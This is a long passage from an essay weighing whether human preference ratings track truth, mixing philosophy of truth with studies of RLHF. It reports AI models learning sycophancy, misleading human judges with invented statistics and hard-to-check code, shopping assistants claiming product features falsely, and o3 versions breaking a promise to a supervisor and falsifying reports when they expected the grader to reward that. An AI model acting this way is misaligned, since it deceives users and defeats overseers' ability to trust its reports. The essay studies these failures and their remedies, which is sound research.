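The covariance is positive when agreeing answers have larger weights on average than corrections. Training then makes the model more sycophantic, whereas it makes the model less sycophantic if corrections have the larger average weight. The covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $p$ is the starting share of agreeing answers, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers.

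Suppose that the untrained model agrees with the user about antibiotics 30% of the time, and that agreeing answers score 0.5 while corrections score 0. At strength 2, agreeing answers have a weight of $e^{1} \approx 2.72$ and corrections a weight of 1. The covariance is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 1.72 \approx 0.36$, and $Z_k$ is $0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.7 \approx 1.52$. Dividing the covariance by $Z_k$ gives an increase of about 24 percentage points, so the trained model agrees about 54% of the time. At strength 4, it agrees about 76% of the time, even though the raters' scores are the same.

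The starting share matters too, as the same calculation shows for a model that rarely agrees to begin with.

| Agreement before training | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that this mechanism has little to amplify when a model is confident in its own knowledge. That holds in the second row until the optimization becomes very strong.

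Real scores vary within each group. When optimization is weak, only the averages matter, and sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have the higher mean score. When optimization is strong, a few exceptional answers can reverse the direction. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually clear and kind, score 4, so that corrections average 0.2. If 30% of answers agree at the start, that share rises to about 35% at strength 0.5 but falls to about 2% at strength 2, because the excellent corrections now dominate. Exceptionally charming errors could increase agreement in the same way. So a reward model's average preference for agreement or correction isn't enough to predict the effect of hard training against it.

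### From raters' choices to the reward

The difference in scores comes from the raters' comparisons, and only those between an agreeing answer and a correction matter directly here. For each such pair, we can take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the reward model's formula fits the raters' preferences and there is enough data, the average of these log-odds equals the mean score of the agreeing answers minus the mean score of the corrections.

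The difference of 0.5 in the worked example corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time.

But a reward model can favour corrections even when raters usually choose agreement, because the average log-odds is not a count of wins. If agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where they are blatantly wrong, they still win 54% of all comparisons. Yet the average log-odds is about −0.09, because a near-certain defeat counts for much more than a narrow victory. Where the formula doesn't fit the raters' preferences, the result holds only if the bias is large enough to outweigh the misfit.

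Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. They might also share the misconception and reward the answer that matches their own view. Habermas's conditions apply differently to these cases, because a rater who chooses warmth over accuracy isn't responding to reasons about antibiotics, while one who shares the misconception may take the question seriously but need somebody who can contradict her. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is sure to share the belief.

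To see how common the tilt is, the researchers took questions from standard tests of factual knowledge and added a user's mistaken guess. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising, and adds that they think so but aren't sure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer by asking if it is sure. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that backed the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Style may explain some of the difference, since the instructions to support the user could also have produced more encouraging prose.

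They then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They drew several answers to each prompt from a separate model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, so more draws meant stronger selection. As the number of draws grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and fell on those where it had scored correction higher. Both results support the theory's main prediction. The reward models had only 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones, so the 30–40% figure may not apply to those.

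### Judges who try to be right

Raters might do better if developers asked them whether an answer is correct instead of which answer they prefer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge correctness in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their models are old and small by current standards, but few experiments have measured the effect of RLHF on human judges so carefully.

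Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge programs, with ten minutes for each. The readers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so they had good reason to care about accuracy. The researchers compared models before and after training, and counted how often judges accepted wrong answers on questions that both versions got wrong.

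| Task | What the training signal imitated | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's judgements of which answer was right | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | People's habit of trying a few simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made approval more common but barely improved correctness. In the programming task, the judges' approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the trained model's programs than for the original model's. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't getting careless.

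Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were consistent, and some included invented statistics. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the judges relied on running tests. Its wrong programs often passed every test the judges wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet the judges more easily recognized the original model's program as wrong.

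Habermas's conditions help explain why asking the right question was not enough. The judges wanted the truth, but they couldn't ask where a statistic came from, and nobody argued for the other answer. They agreed because of what looked like reasons, and training had made those look more convincing. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore probably came from the training signal rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

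### Customers who are pleased too soon

*Machine Bullshit* found that training weakened the link between what a model had been told and what it claimed. It tested models that Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had trained as shopping assistants in *RLHS*. That training used no human feedback. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, read two conversations with the assistant and chose the one with better service before learning whether the purchase had turned out well. The results are therefore good evidence of what training for immediate satisfaction does, but weak evidence of how often real customers would reward the same behavior.

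The assistant model had information about three products that the customer couldn't see. When the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The share of conversations with a perfect satisfaction rating also rose, to more than 80%.

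A speaker can satisfy Habermas's claim to truth without satisfying his claim to sincerity, and the researchers measured approximately both. They compared the assistant's claims with the information it was given to assess truth, and with the probability it gave to the same statement in a multiple-choice question to assess sincerity. Their index of indifference runs from 0, where claims follow that probability exactly, to 1, where the two are unrelated, and training raised it by 0.285. It is debatable whether such a probability amounts to a belief, but a hearer has little reason to trust a speaker whose assertions have little to do with it.

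Some of the harm came from statements that were literally true. A financial adviser who mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risk says nothing false. The researchers estimated that the harm to shoppers from such misleading truths rose from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after it, on a scale where the best purchase counts as 1 and an unsuitable one as −1. A rater who checked each sentence for accuracy would have passed these answers, though they were strategic in Habermas's sense.

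OpenAI met the same problem with real users when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

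OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Thumbs ratings also come from the person who asked the question, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy. The case is consistent with that conjecture but does not test it, because OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

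The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Approval was both part of the training signal and a test of the result, and a model that has become better at winning approval will tend to pass such a test.

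### What happens when the grader's wishes change

Unlike the strawberry seller's sign, which can't adjust to a new customer, a capable model might adjust to a new judge if training has taught it to infer what its judge wants and supply that. This would be closer to strategic action in Habermas's full sense, because the model's behavior would depend on what it inferred about the judge.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers trained one copy on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another on documents with these preferences reversed. They used documents because a model told directly what its grader likes might recognize the test. A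 model that cares about what its developers intend should follow the leadership in both cases.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish the job. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty thus depended much more than the early version's on whether it expected the grader to reward honesty. A similar pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

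They also used preferences with no moral content, such as a choice between two equivalent ways to write a list in Python. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the grader's influence relative to users, leadership and an invented EU law grew during training, while the balance among those three changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the late versions had merely become better at absorbing documents.

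The study covers a single training run graded by an automatic program for scoring code, so the results don't show that models try to please human raters in this way. They are relevant to the hope that verifiable rewards would avoid the problem, because a model can learn to aim at whatever a unit test rewards, even though the test can't be flattered. Such a model's promises are a poor guide to its conduct, because it will keep them only where it expects that to affect its grade.

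### Measuring the bias and correcting it

The defender of preference training has a good answer to part of this. The evidence doesn't show that preferences always reward agreement. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, agreeing answers had the higher average score on only about a third of the prompts, and where corrections scored higher, selection made the model less sycophantic. OpenAI's main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy before the update weakened it. (OpenAI draws on several kinds of signal, including whether answers are correct, so this isn't purely a credit to preferences.)

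A bias that developers can measure is also one they can try to remove. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to training that stops it from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example, $m_1/m_0 = e^{0.5k}$, so the penalty is 0.5 at every strength. This exactly cancels the advantage of agreement, and the trained model still agrees 30% of the time. It is the closest model to what ordinary preference training would have produced among those no more sycophantic than the starting model, so it should keep most of the other benefits. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model this way, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when the developers selected among several answers. They also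 warn that a program that detects agreement will make errors, which the language model may learn to exploit.

Another remedy is to change what raters know when they judge. Liang and colleagues showed the simulated customer a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. An assistant that sold a television without the required resolution got a poor rating, however pleasant it had been. When customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of their purchases fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Both satisfaction and real value rose when customers rated with hindsight. The assistant trained with hindsight also did better on general tests of truthfulness than the one trained on immediate ratings, and people in an online study made better purchases with its help and were more satisfied.

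Hindsight works because the outcome doesn't depend on how persuasively the assistant talks. Liang and colleagues don't show the conversation to the model that simulates the outcome, so the assistant gains nothing by making things sound better than they are. The method works better for advice about televisions than for advice about colds, because colds clear up anyway. A rater who learned that the user took antibiotics and felt better might approve of the warm answer even more firmly.

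Both remedies rely on a standard other than the approval they correct. The penalty applies only where the user's belief is false, because penalizing all agreement would push the model to contradict users who are right. Someone therefore has to know which beliefs are false, and they can't learn this from the raters' choices, because the penalty is meant to correct the bias in those choices.

The defender can again reply that the other standard came from people who judged under better conditions. In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, for example, groups of three to five people had settled the correct answers without a time limit. But the defender needs rater approval to be close to ideal endorsement, and here the raters' verdict needs correcting. The penalty helps the user with a cold only if the developers have already marked the belief that antibiotics shorten colds as false,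 and they can't learn that it is false by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

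## Putnam and Wright: judgements that would survive further scrutiny

A developer who penalizes agreement with false beliefs, or who shows raters how a purchase turned out, corrects the raters' verdicts using a judgement made under better conditions. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam and the British philosopher Crispin Wright both explain truth in terms of such improvements. For Putnam, a claim is true if people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions. Wright asks whether the justification people can get now would hold up as they learned more. Their theories suit a defender of preference training better than Peirce's or Habermas's do, because one rater's verdict today might already be the one that better judges would reach.

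### Approaching the ideal

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam proposed that truth is "an idealization of rational acceptability". He was opposing what he called metaphysical realism, the view that a theory could pass every test people might apply and still be false. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, quotes Putnam's explanation that truth depends on justification of some kind, but not on justification "here and now". Doctors who bled their patients may have been justified by the standards of their time, but on Putnam's view their belief was false because better-placed people would not accept it.

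Putnam compared ideal conditions with the frictionless planes of physics textbooks. A block sliding down a slope of angle $\theta$ accelerates at

$$a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ measures the friction. On a 30-degree slope with $\mu = 0.1$, the block accelerates about 17% more slowly than it would without friction. With $\mu = 0.01$ the shortfall is 1.7%. Nobody can make a frictionless plane, but the idea is useful because real surfaces come close to one. Putnam thought that ideal conditions for judging a claim are likewise out of reach but possible to approach. This is the best support the approximation premise gets from any of these theories, since a rater with more time and better sources would be like a block on a smoother slope.

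But Putnam added that we can't "even be absolutely certain that we have come sufficiently close" to epistemically ideal conditions. Engineers can measure a surface's coefficient of friction, $\mu$, and work out how far it is from frictionless, but nobody has a similar measure of how far a rater's conditions are from ideal. More investigation also doesn't have to reduce error steadily. A rater who spends an extra hour on websites that recommend antibiotics for colds will become surer of her mistake, until she finds a clinical trial and changes her mind at once.

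In 1990 Putnam made the proposal more practical. Readers had taken him to mean one perfect situation in which people could settle every question, but he said he had never thought this possible. Good conditions for judging a claim depend on what the claim is. To judge whether there is a chair in his study, he should look while he is in the study with the lights on, his eyesight working and his mind clear. He suggested talking of better and worse situations for judging particular statements.

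A rater with an article in front of her is in a very good situation to judge whether a summary names someone the article never mentions. To judge a claim about antibiotics equally well, she would need the trial results and the skill to read them. The approximation premise could therefore be true of some claims and false of others, so its defender has to argue for it subject by subject.

### Why Putnam withdrew the theory

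By the early 1990s Putnam no longer defended any theory of this type. In lectures published in 1994, he discussed the claim that Lizzie Borden, the defendant in a famous American murder trial, killed her parents with an axe, which may be true even if nobody can ever establish it. He wrote that what makes it true, if it is, "is simply that Lizzie Borden killed her ...". Its truth doesn't depend on what anyone would be justified in believing about the case.

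Putnam also saw a difficulty with the ideal conditions themselves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a dilemma about how to specify those conditions and decide whether people have met them. Doing this from outside every human theory would require the God's-eye view that Putnam had rejected. Doing it from inside our current theory would mean judging our present standards by those same standards. Putnam moved to what he called natural realism, the view that people perceive external things directly and that true empirical statements correspond to states of affairs that obtain.

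The dilemma is a problem for anyone who claims that raters work under nearly ideal conditions. Suppose a company tests its medical raters with an exam written by people who believe that antibiotics shorten colds. The raters with the top marks will share the mistake, and the rating conditions will look excellent by the company's own standards.

### Justification that lasts

Wright had already suggested a way to avoid describing a perfect situation. In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), he called a claim superassertible if people are, or could be, justified in making it, and some justification for it would survive any amount of further scrutiny and any improvement in their information. In symbols,

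$$S \text{ is superassertible} \iff \exists I\;\forall J \geq I:\; J \text{ justifies } S$$

Here $I$ is a state of information that people can reach, and $J \geq I$ means that $J$ is $I$ or an improvement on it.

Suppose a forager identifies a mushroom as edible from its cap and gills. A friend then makes a spore print, which suggests that the mushroom is poisonous. That evening they discover that the print came from a different mushroom. The forager's claim lost its justification for an afternoon, but it is still superassertible if nothing anyone could learn after the discovery would overturn it. A claim that has passed ten checks is not superassertible if an eleventh would permanently overturn it.

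Putnam asks what people would accept under ideal conditions, which nobody has ever been in, whereas Wright asks whether justification that people have or could get would survive further scrutiny. On Putnam's theory, the defender has to show that a rater's situation is close to ideal, and no one can measure how close it is. On Wright's, the defender doesn't have to show this, because the rater may already be in state $I$, as she probably is after carefully comparing the summary with the article.

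Wright claimed only that truth could consist in superassertibility on subjects where surviving scrutiny explains why a claim is true. A joke may be funny *because* well-informed people would go on finding it funny. The explanation seems to run the other way for the claim that antibiotics don't shorten colds, which would survive scrutiny because the drugs don't act on viruses. So in medicine, superassertibility looks like an excellent sign of truth, but the reply works only if superassertibility is what makes the claim true.

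### The best form of the reply

The defender can now say that a rater's verdict counts as ideal endorsement if she has reasons for it and more time, evidence and expertise would not overturn it. The approximation premise becomes the claim that most of raters' verdicts on factual matters meet this standard. Approval of the warm answer about antibiotics is an exception, because a short conversation with a pharmacist would overturn any belief that the answer was right.

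The requirement that she have reasons matters because a rater can be right by luck. Suppose she picks the correct answer about antibiotics because its sentences are shorter. No further evidence would reverse that choice, but the same habit will lead her to pick a false answer when that one has the shorter sentences, and a reward model learns from the habit.

The great advantage of this version is that people can test it. They can draw a sample of verdicts, give them to better-placed judges with as much time as they need, and count how many the judges overturn. If the judges overturn 50 out of 1,000, the rate for the whole collection is probably between about 4% and 6.5%. The sample should come from the answers that optimization favours, since errors are likely to be concentrated there. A good result would still be provisional, because a later audit may overturn verdicts that survived this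 one.

### What happened when people checked again

Some expert opinions in mathematics have recently been checked very thoroughly. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers, and the classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of them. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list is complete in more than 500 articles, and Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* presented the 15,000-page proof to general readers in 1985. Hardly anyone can have read all of it, so most mathematicians who relied on it were trusting others.

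In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked version of the proof. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to rewrite the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), most of the problems this exposed were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. The classification itself is correct, though there were 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, or roughly one for every 440 pages.

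The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that mathematicians use to show that the list is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they proved it another way.

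For forty years, specialists accepted a true theorem on the strength of a proof with a false step. Their verdict survived the audit even though their published justification failed. Wright's definition allows for this, since it requires only that *some* justification should last. But this means that even a very low rate of overturned verdicts wouldn't show that the people who gave them had lasting reasons. The specialists probably had other grounds for confidence, because an error in such a central theorem would be likely to cause problems elsewhere, whereas a rater who guesses correctly has no such grounds.

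Fermat's Last Theorem has also survived further scrutiny. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a complete formal proof, with no unproved placeholders, that the company's AI model Claude wrote in about eleven days.

In 1976 Robert Aumann published a proof that, roughly, two people who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly go on disagreeing about how probable something is. Axiom's software found that Aumann had stated one of the assumptions in the proof without proving it. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard and used it in research, asked colleagues about the gap. As *Fortune* reported in *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), they told him that the assumption made sense and that Aumann knew it. An unproved assumption may well be true, but the colleagues' confidence seems to have come from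 Aumann's reputation, so their agreement added little evidence beyond his own judgement.

Famous theorems are also a favourably biased sample, because people tend to formalize results they already trust. New work has had less time to attract critics. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By mid-November, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a sign error had led to the retraction of three of the papers, all without Lean code.

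The evidence about raters is worse, and there is much less of it. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, judges accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, but that isn't the share of all approvals that further scrutiny would overturn.

Revel and colleagues compared ordinary preference labels with a second opinion from a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, rather than from experts. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of the pairs, and the researchers' own reading confirmed that answers were often indistinguishable. For some pairs, the reward model disagreed with the rater both before and after training on the dataset. Where GPT-4 Turbo found a difference in these pairs, its choice matched the rater's only 34% of the time, compared with 86% in pairs where the reward model agreed with the rater both times. These figures don't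 show who was right. But if most pairs contain no clear difference, further scrutiny would have little to confirm or overturn in most of the verdicts.

Several things could explain why the mathematicians did so much better. They had written down their reasons, so that forty years later Axiom could find the exact assertion that failed, whereas a rater usually records only her choice. Mathematicians also kept using the results in further work, where a false theorem might have led to a contradiction, while nobody builds on a rater's verdict on a cold remedy after it goes into a dataset. And mathematicians agree to an unusual degree on what counts as a valid step, so a referee would have to reject a proof if a step didn't follow, even if she found the proof friendly and reassuring.

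The audit that vindicated the mathematicians was the kind of check that verifiable rewards rely on. People still have to judge whether the definitions in the code match what mathematicians mean, so human endorsement has a role, but a much smaller one than in rating.

### From "could be known" to "is known"

The truth premise has difficulties too, including a short logical argument that applies to any theory on which every truth could be known. The American logician Frederic Fitch published the argument in 1963, but it came from an anonymous referee's report of 1945. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), researchers discovered in 2005 that the referee was Alonzo Church, one of the founders of computer science.

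Suppose that a jar holds an even number of lentils, and that its owner cooks them without counting. Let $q$ be the claim that the number was even. Write $Kp$ for "someone at some time knows that $p$" and $\Diamond p$ for "it is possible that $p$". The argument runs as follows:

1. Assume that every truth could be known. For any claim $p$, $\;p \rightarrow \Diamond Kp$.
2. Suppose that $q$ is true and nobody ever knows it: $\;q \wedge \neg Kq$.
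3. Line 2 is then a truth, so by line 1 someone could know it: $\;\Diamond K(q \wedge \neg Kq)$.
4. Imagine that someone does know it: $\;K(q \wedge \neg Kq)$.
5. Anyone who knows that two things are so knows each of them: $\;Kq \wedge K\neg Kq$.
6. Whatever people know is true, so $K\neg Kq$ gives $\neg Kq$, and we have $\;Kq \wedge \neg Kq$.
7. That is a contradiction, so line 4 is false: $\;\neg K(q \wedge \neg Kq)$.
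8. Lines 4 to 7 used only logic and the meaning of "know", so line 4 could not have been true: $\;\neg\Diamond K(q \wedge \neg Kq)$.
9. Line 8 contradicts line 3, so no claim can be as line 2 supposes: $\;\neg\exists p\,(p \wedge \neg Kp)$.
10. Therefore every truth is known: $\;p \rightarrow Kp$.

The trouble comes from the claim "the number was even, and nobody ever knows it". This could easily be true, but anyone who found out that the number was even would make the second half of the claim false.

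A defender might answer that the truth premise is about what people *would* accept and doesn't say that every truth could be known. Wright agrees that getting from the premise to that conclusion takes two further assumptions, that ideal conditions are always possible and that acceptance under them amounts to knowledge. But he shows that a version of the problem arises without them. Ideal judges, being rational, could never accept both parts of the claim "the number was even, and nobody ever rationally believes it". The truth premise then implies that the claim is never true, however many uncounted jars there are.

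Timothy Williamson pointed out in 1982 that the last step fails in intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians use because it ties truth to proof. In that logic, ruling out the failure of a claim doesn't establish the claim, so line 9 yields only $p \rightarrow \neg\neg Kp$, which means that if p is true, it is false that nobody ever knows p. It still follows that if nobody ever knows the number was even, it wasn't even. By the same reasoning, if nobody ever knows that it was *not* even, then it is false that it was not even. If the jar is never counted, nobody knows either claim, and the two results contradict each other. The intuitionist must therefore deny that any claim stays undecided, while also denying that every claim gets decided. Intuitionistic logic allows this combination, and the philosopher Michael Dummett welcomed it. To defend the use of raters this way, a defender of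 preference training would have to revise ordinary reasoning about things like the number of lentils in a jar.

Dorothy Edgington's reply keeps ordinary logic and changes what the judges know. A person who counts the lentils in another possible situation could know that in *our* situation, where nobody counts them, the number was even. Every actual truth could then be known in some possible situation. Williamson objected that this person can't single out our situation, because she has no causal contact with it and her word "actually" refers to her own. If he is right, the truth premise would depend on ideal judges having thoughts they can't have.

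Others restrict the principle. Neil Tennant applies it only to claims that people could know without contradiction, which excludes the problematic claim about the jar. Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Hand objected that the restriction's only purpose is to avoid the paradox. Tennant answered that philosophers normally make such restrictions when they clarify a concept, and that the real dispute was always about the remaining claims. Dummett restricts the principle further, to basic statements, and builds up the truth of other statements from these, so that "$q$, and nobody ever knows $q$" is true if both of its parts are.

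Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno argue that the paradox returns for restricted principles that run in both directions, as the truth premise does. They assume that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. If $q$ is true, then $\Diamond Kq$, and by their assumption $\Diamond KKq$. Applying the two-way principle from right to left to the claim $Kq$ then gives $Kq$, so $q$ is known. Their assumption is open to doubt, since people often know things without considering whether they know them. It is also unclear whether Dummett would count $Kq$ as basic.

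Some kind of restriction is probably the defender's best choice, because "antibiotics shorten colds" is an ordinary claim that causes no paradox. But the truth premise then no longer covers every truth. On Tennant's version, something other than ideal endorsement must make the excluded claims true. Suppose one such claim is that the number of lentils is even and nobody counted them. If those two facts are enough to make it true, it is hard to see why the first fact isn't enough to make "the number of lentils is even" true when somebody does count them. Dummett's version handles this better, since he can say that endorsement explains the basic truths and logic explains the others.

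### When looking changes the answer

The second logical difficulty is a mistake that the philosopher Robert Shope named the "conditional fallacy" in 1978. People make it when they explain how things are by what would happen in certain circumstances and forget that those circumstances would change how things are. For example, someone might say that the light in a closed fridge is off if and only if you would see that it was off if you opened the door to look. That is wrong, because opening the door turns the light on.

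The truth premise fails in the same way for the claim "ideal conditions never obtain". Putnam thought that nobody could attain such conditions, so he should say that the claim is true. The truth premise then implies that people under ideal conditions would accept it. But the claim would be false under those conditions, and ideal conditions are supposed to prevent people from accepting falsehoods. If they instead recognised that their conditions were ideal and rejected the claim, the truth premise would make it false. It would follow that ideal conditions do obtain at some time, which a definition of truth shouldn't be able to prove.

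Alvin Plantinga had reached a similar conclusion in 1982 without assuming that ideal judges would recognize their situation. Let $C$ be the claim that conditions are ideal, and suppose that the truth premise holds necessarily, as a definition should:

1. Any claim is true if and only if people would accept it if $C$ were true.
2. Suppose $C$ could be true without people accepting $C$.
3. In that case $C$ would be true, but it would be false that people would accept $C$ if $C$ were true. This contradicts line 1, applied to $C$ itself.
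4. So, necessarily, if $C$ is true, people accept $C$.
5. So people would accept $C$ if it were true.
6. By line 1, $C$ is true, which means that conditions are ideal already.

Putnam's later view seems to avoid the argument, which needs the same conditions to be ideal for judging every claim, including $C$. If good conditions vary with the subject, those for judging whether there is a chair in the study need not be good for judging whether those conditions hold. Wright doubts that this is enough. Someone with a clear head in a well-lit study seems equally well placed to judge that she is in a well-lit study. The fridge-light problem also remains wherever carefully examining a claim would change whether it is true. "No expert has ever checked this answer" is true of many answers in training data, but it would become false of any answer that an expert checked.

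Wright's own solution is to move a bracket. Let $G$ stand for conditions good enough for judging $P$, and let $X \Rightarrow Y$ mean that if $X$ were so, $Y$ would be so. The truth premise has the form

$$P \text{ is true} \;\leftrightarrow\; (G \Rightarrow P \text{ is accepted})$$

and Wright replaces it with

$$G \;\Rightarrow\; (P \text{ is true} \leftrightarrow P \text{ is accepted})$$

If people examined $P$ under good enough conditions, then $P$ would be true if and only if they accepted it. Take the claim "no expert has ever checked this answer". If an expert checked the answer, the claim would be false and the expert would reject it, so truth and acceptance would agree. The same holds for the claim that the number of lentils was even and nobody ever believed it. Someone well placed to judge this would either find that the number was even, and so make the claim false by believing it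 was even, or find that the number was odd. In both cases the claim would be false and she would not accept it.

Wright defends the change by comparing it to how we should describe an omniscient being, which would believe all truths and no falsehoods. If we said that a claim is true if and only if such a being would believe it, Plantinga's reasoning would prove that the being exists. We should say instead that the being would believe whatever would be true if it existed.

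The repair works, but it gives up the idea that endorsement makes a judgement true, which the reply needs. Wright's principle concerns what would be true if people examined a claim properly. It doesn't cover the truth of claims that nobody examines, and Wright accepts that it is no longer an analysis of truth. For antibiotics, it is easy to extend the principle to unexamined claims, because reading clinical trials doesn't alter what the drugs do. But that extension relies on a fact about the drugs that holds whether or not anybody looks. A critic of preference training can accept that good judges would still be right about colds, since they would be right because of that fact and not because they endorse the claim.

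### Spelling out "good enough"

All these versions rely on ideal or sufficiently good conditions. If those are defined as whatever conditions lead people to the truth, the truth premise is trivial, as Brandom warned, and Wright notes that even the most extreme realist could accept it. He therefore requires a "constructive" account of the conditions. The account must build on our ordinary idea of what it takes to judge such a claim, with additions from science where needed, and must not define the conditions as whatever it takes to be right. He admits this is vague, but thinks it no vaguer than our ordinary idea of what makes something visible.

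The requirement is hard to meet for antibiotics. Suppose that, under the account, people must have the result of one well-run trial. With the usual statistical threshold, a trial of a useless drug will wrongly show a benefit about once in 40 times. Requiring two independent trials that agree lowers the chance of this error to 1 in 1,600, and requiring three lowers it to 1 in 64,000, but no finite number of trials lowers it to zero. So people could meet every condition and, through bad luck, accept that antibiotics shorten colds. The defender could say that the claim would then be true, but luck in a trial doesn't change what a drug does. Requiring "enough trials to get the right answer" would make the account circular. Requiring endless trials would bring back Peirce's limit, along with the problem of facts that no inquiry can recover.

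Superassertibility avoids the word "ideal" but still requires a distinction between improving the available information and merely adding to it. If someone slips a forged trial into the file, the rater has one more document but is worse informed. The natural explanation is that the forgery misrepresents what happened to the patients, which again relies on the notion of truth. Wright could answer that further scrutiny would expose the forgery, and the correct claim would regain its justification and keep it. This is a good answer when evidence of the forgery still exists.

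A developer can use a list of good conditions for judging without settling whether such a list could define truth. Access to the trials, ten minutes instead of two, and a rater who understands statistics would each make verdicts on cold remedies more likely to survive further scrutiny. An instruction to judge under whatever conditions lead to the truth wouldn't help her, because it doesn't specify any conditions she could provide.

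## Attempts to bring raters closer to ideal conditions

A defender of preference training can reply that developers can improve raters' working conditions, even if a contractor with two minutes per comparison and no pharmacist to ask is far from an ideal judge. Researchers have tried giving raters an opposing advocate, a mediator, or more expertise, and correcting for their false beliefs. To support the approximation premise, such a procedure has to bring raters' verdicts closer to what ideal judges would accept. Experimenters can check this directly only on questions whose answers they already know. On other questions they can measure how often people agree, but people may agree more often without getting closer to what ideal judges would accept.

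### Two models argue before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models through debate. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question, and a human judge decides which is right. If one model claims that patients on antibiotics got over their colds within a week, the other can point out that patients without antibiotics did too. The judge doesn't have to know the medical literature, because each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Debate helps meet Habermas's condition that every claim be open to challenge. It also suits Wright's theory, since the winning answer has already withstood some further scrutiny from an able opponent. The proposal relies on the assumption that lies are harder to tell convincingly than to refute.

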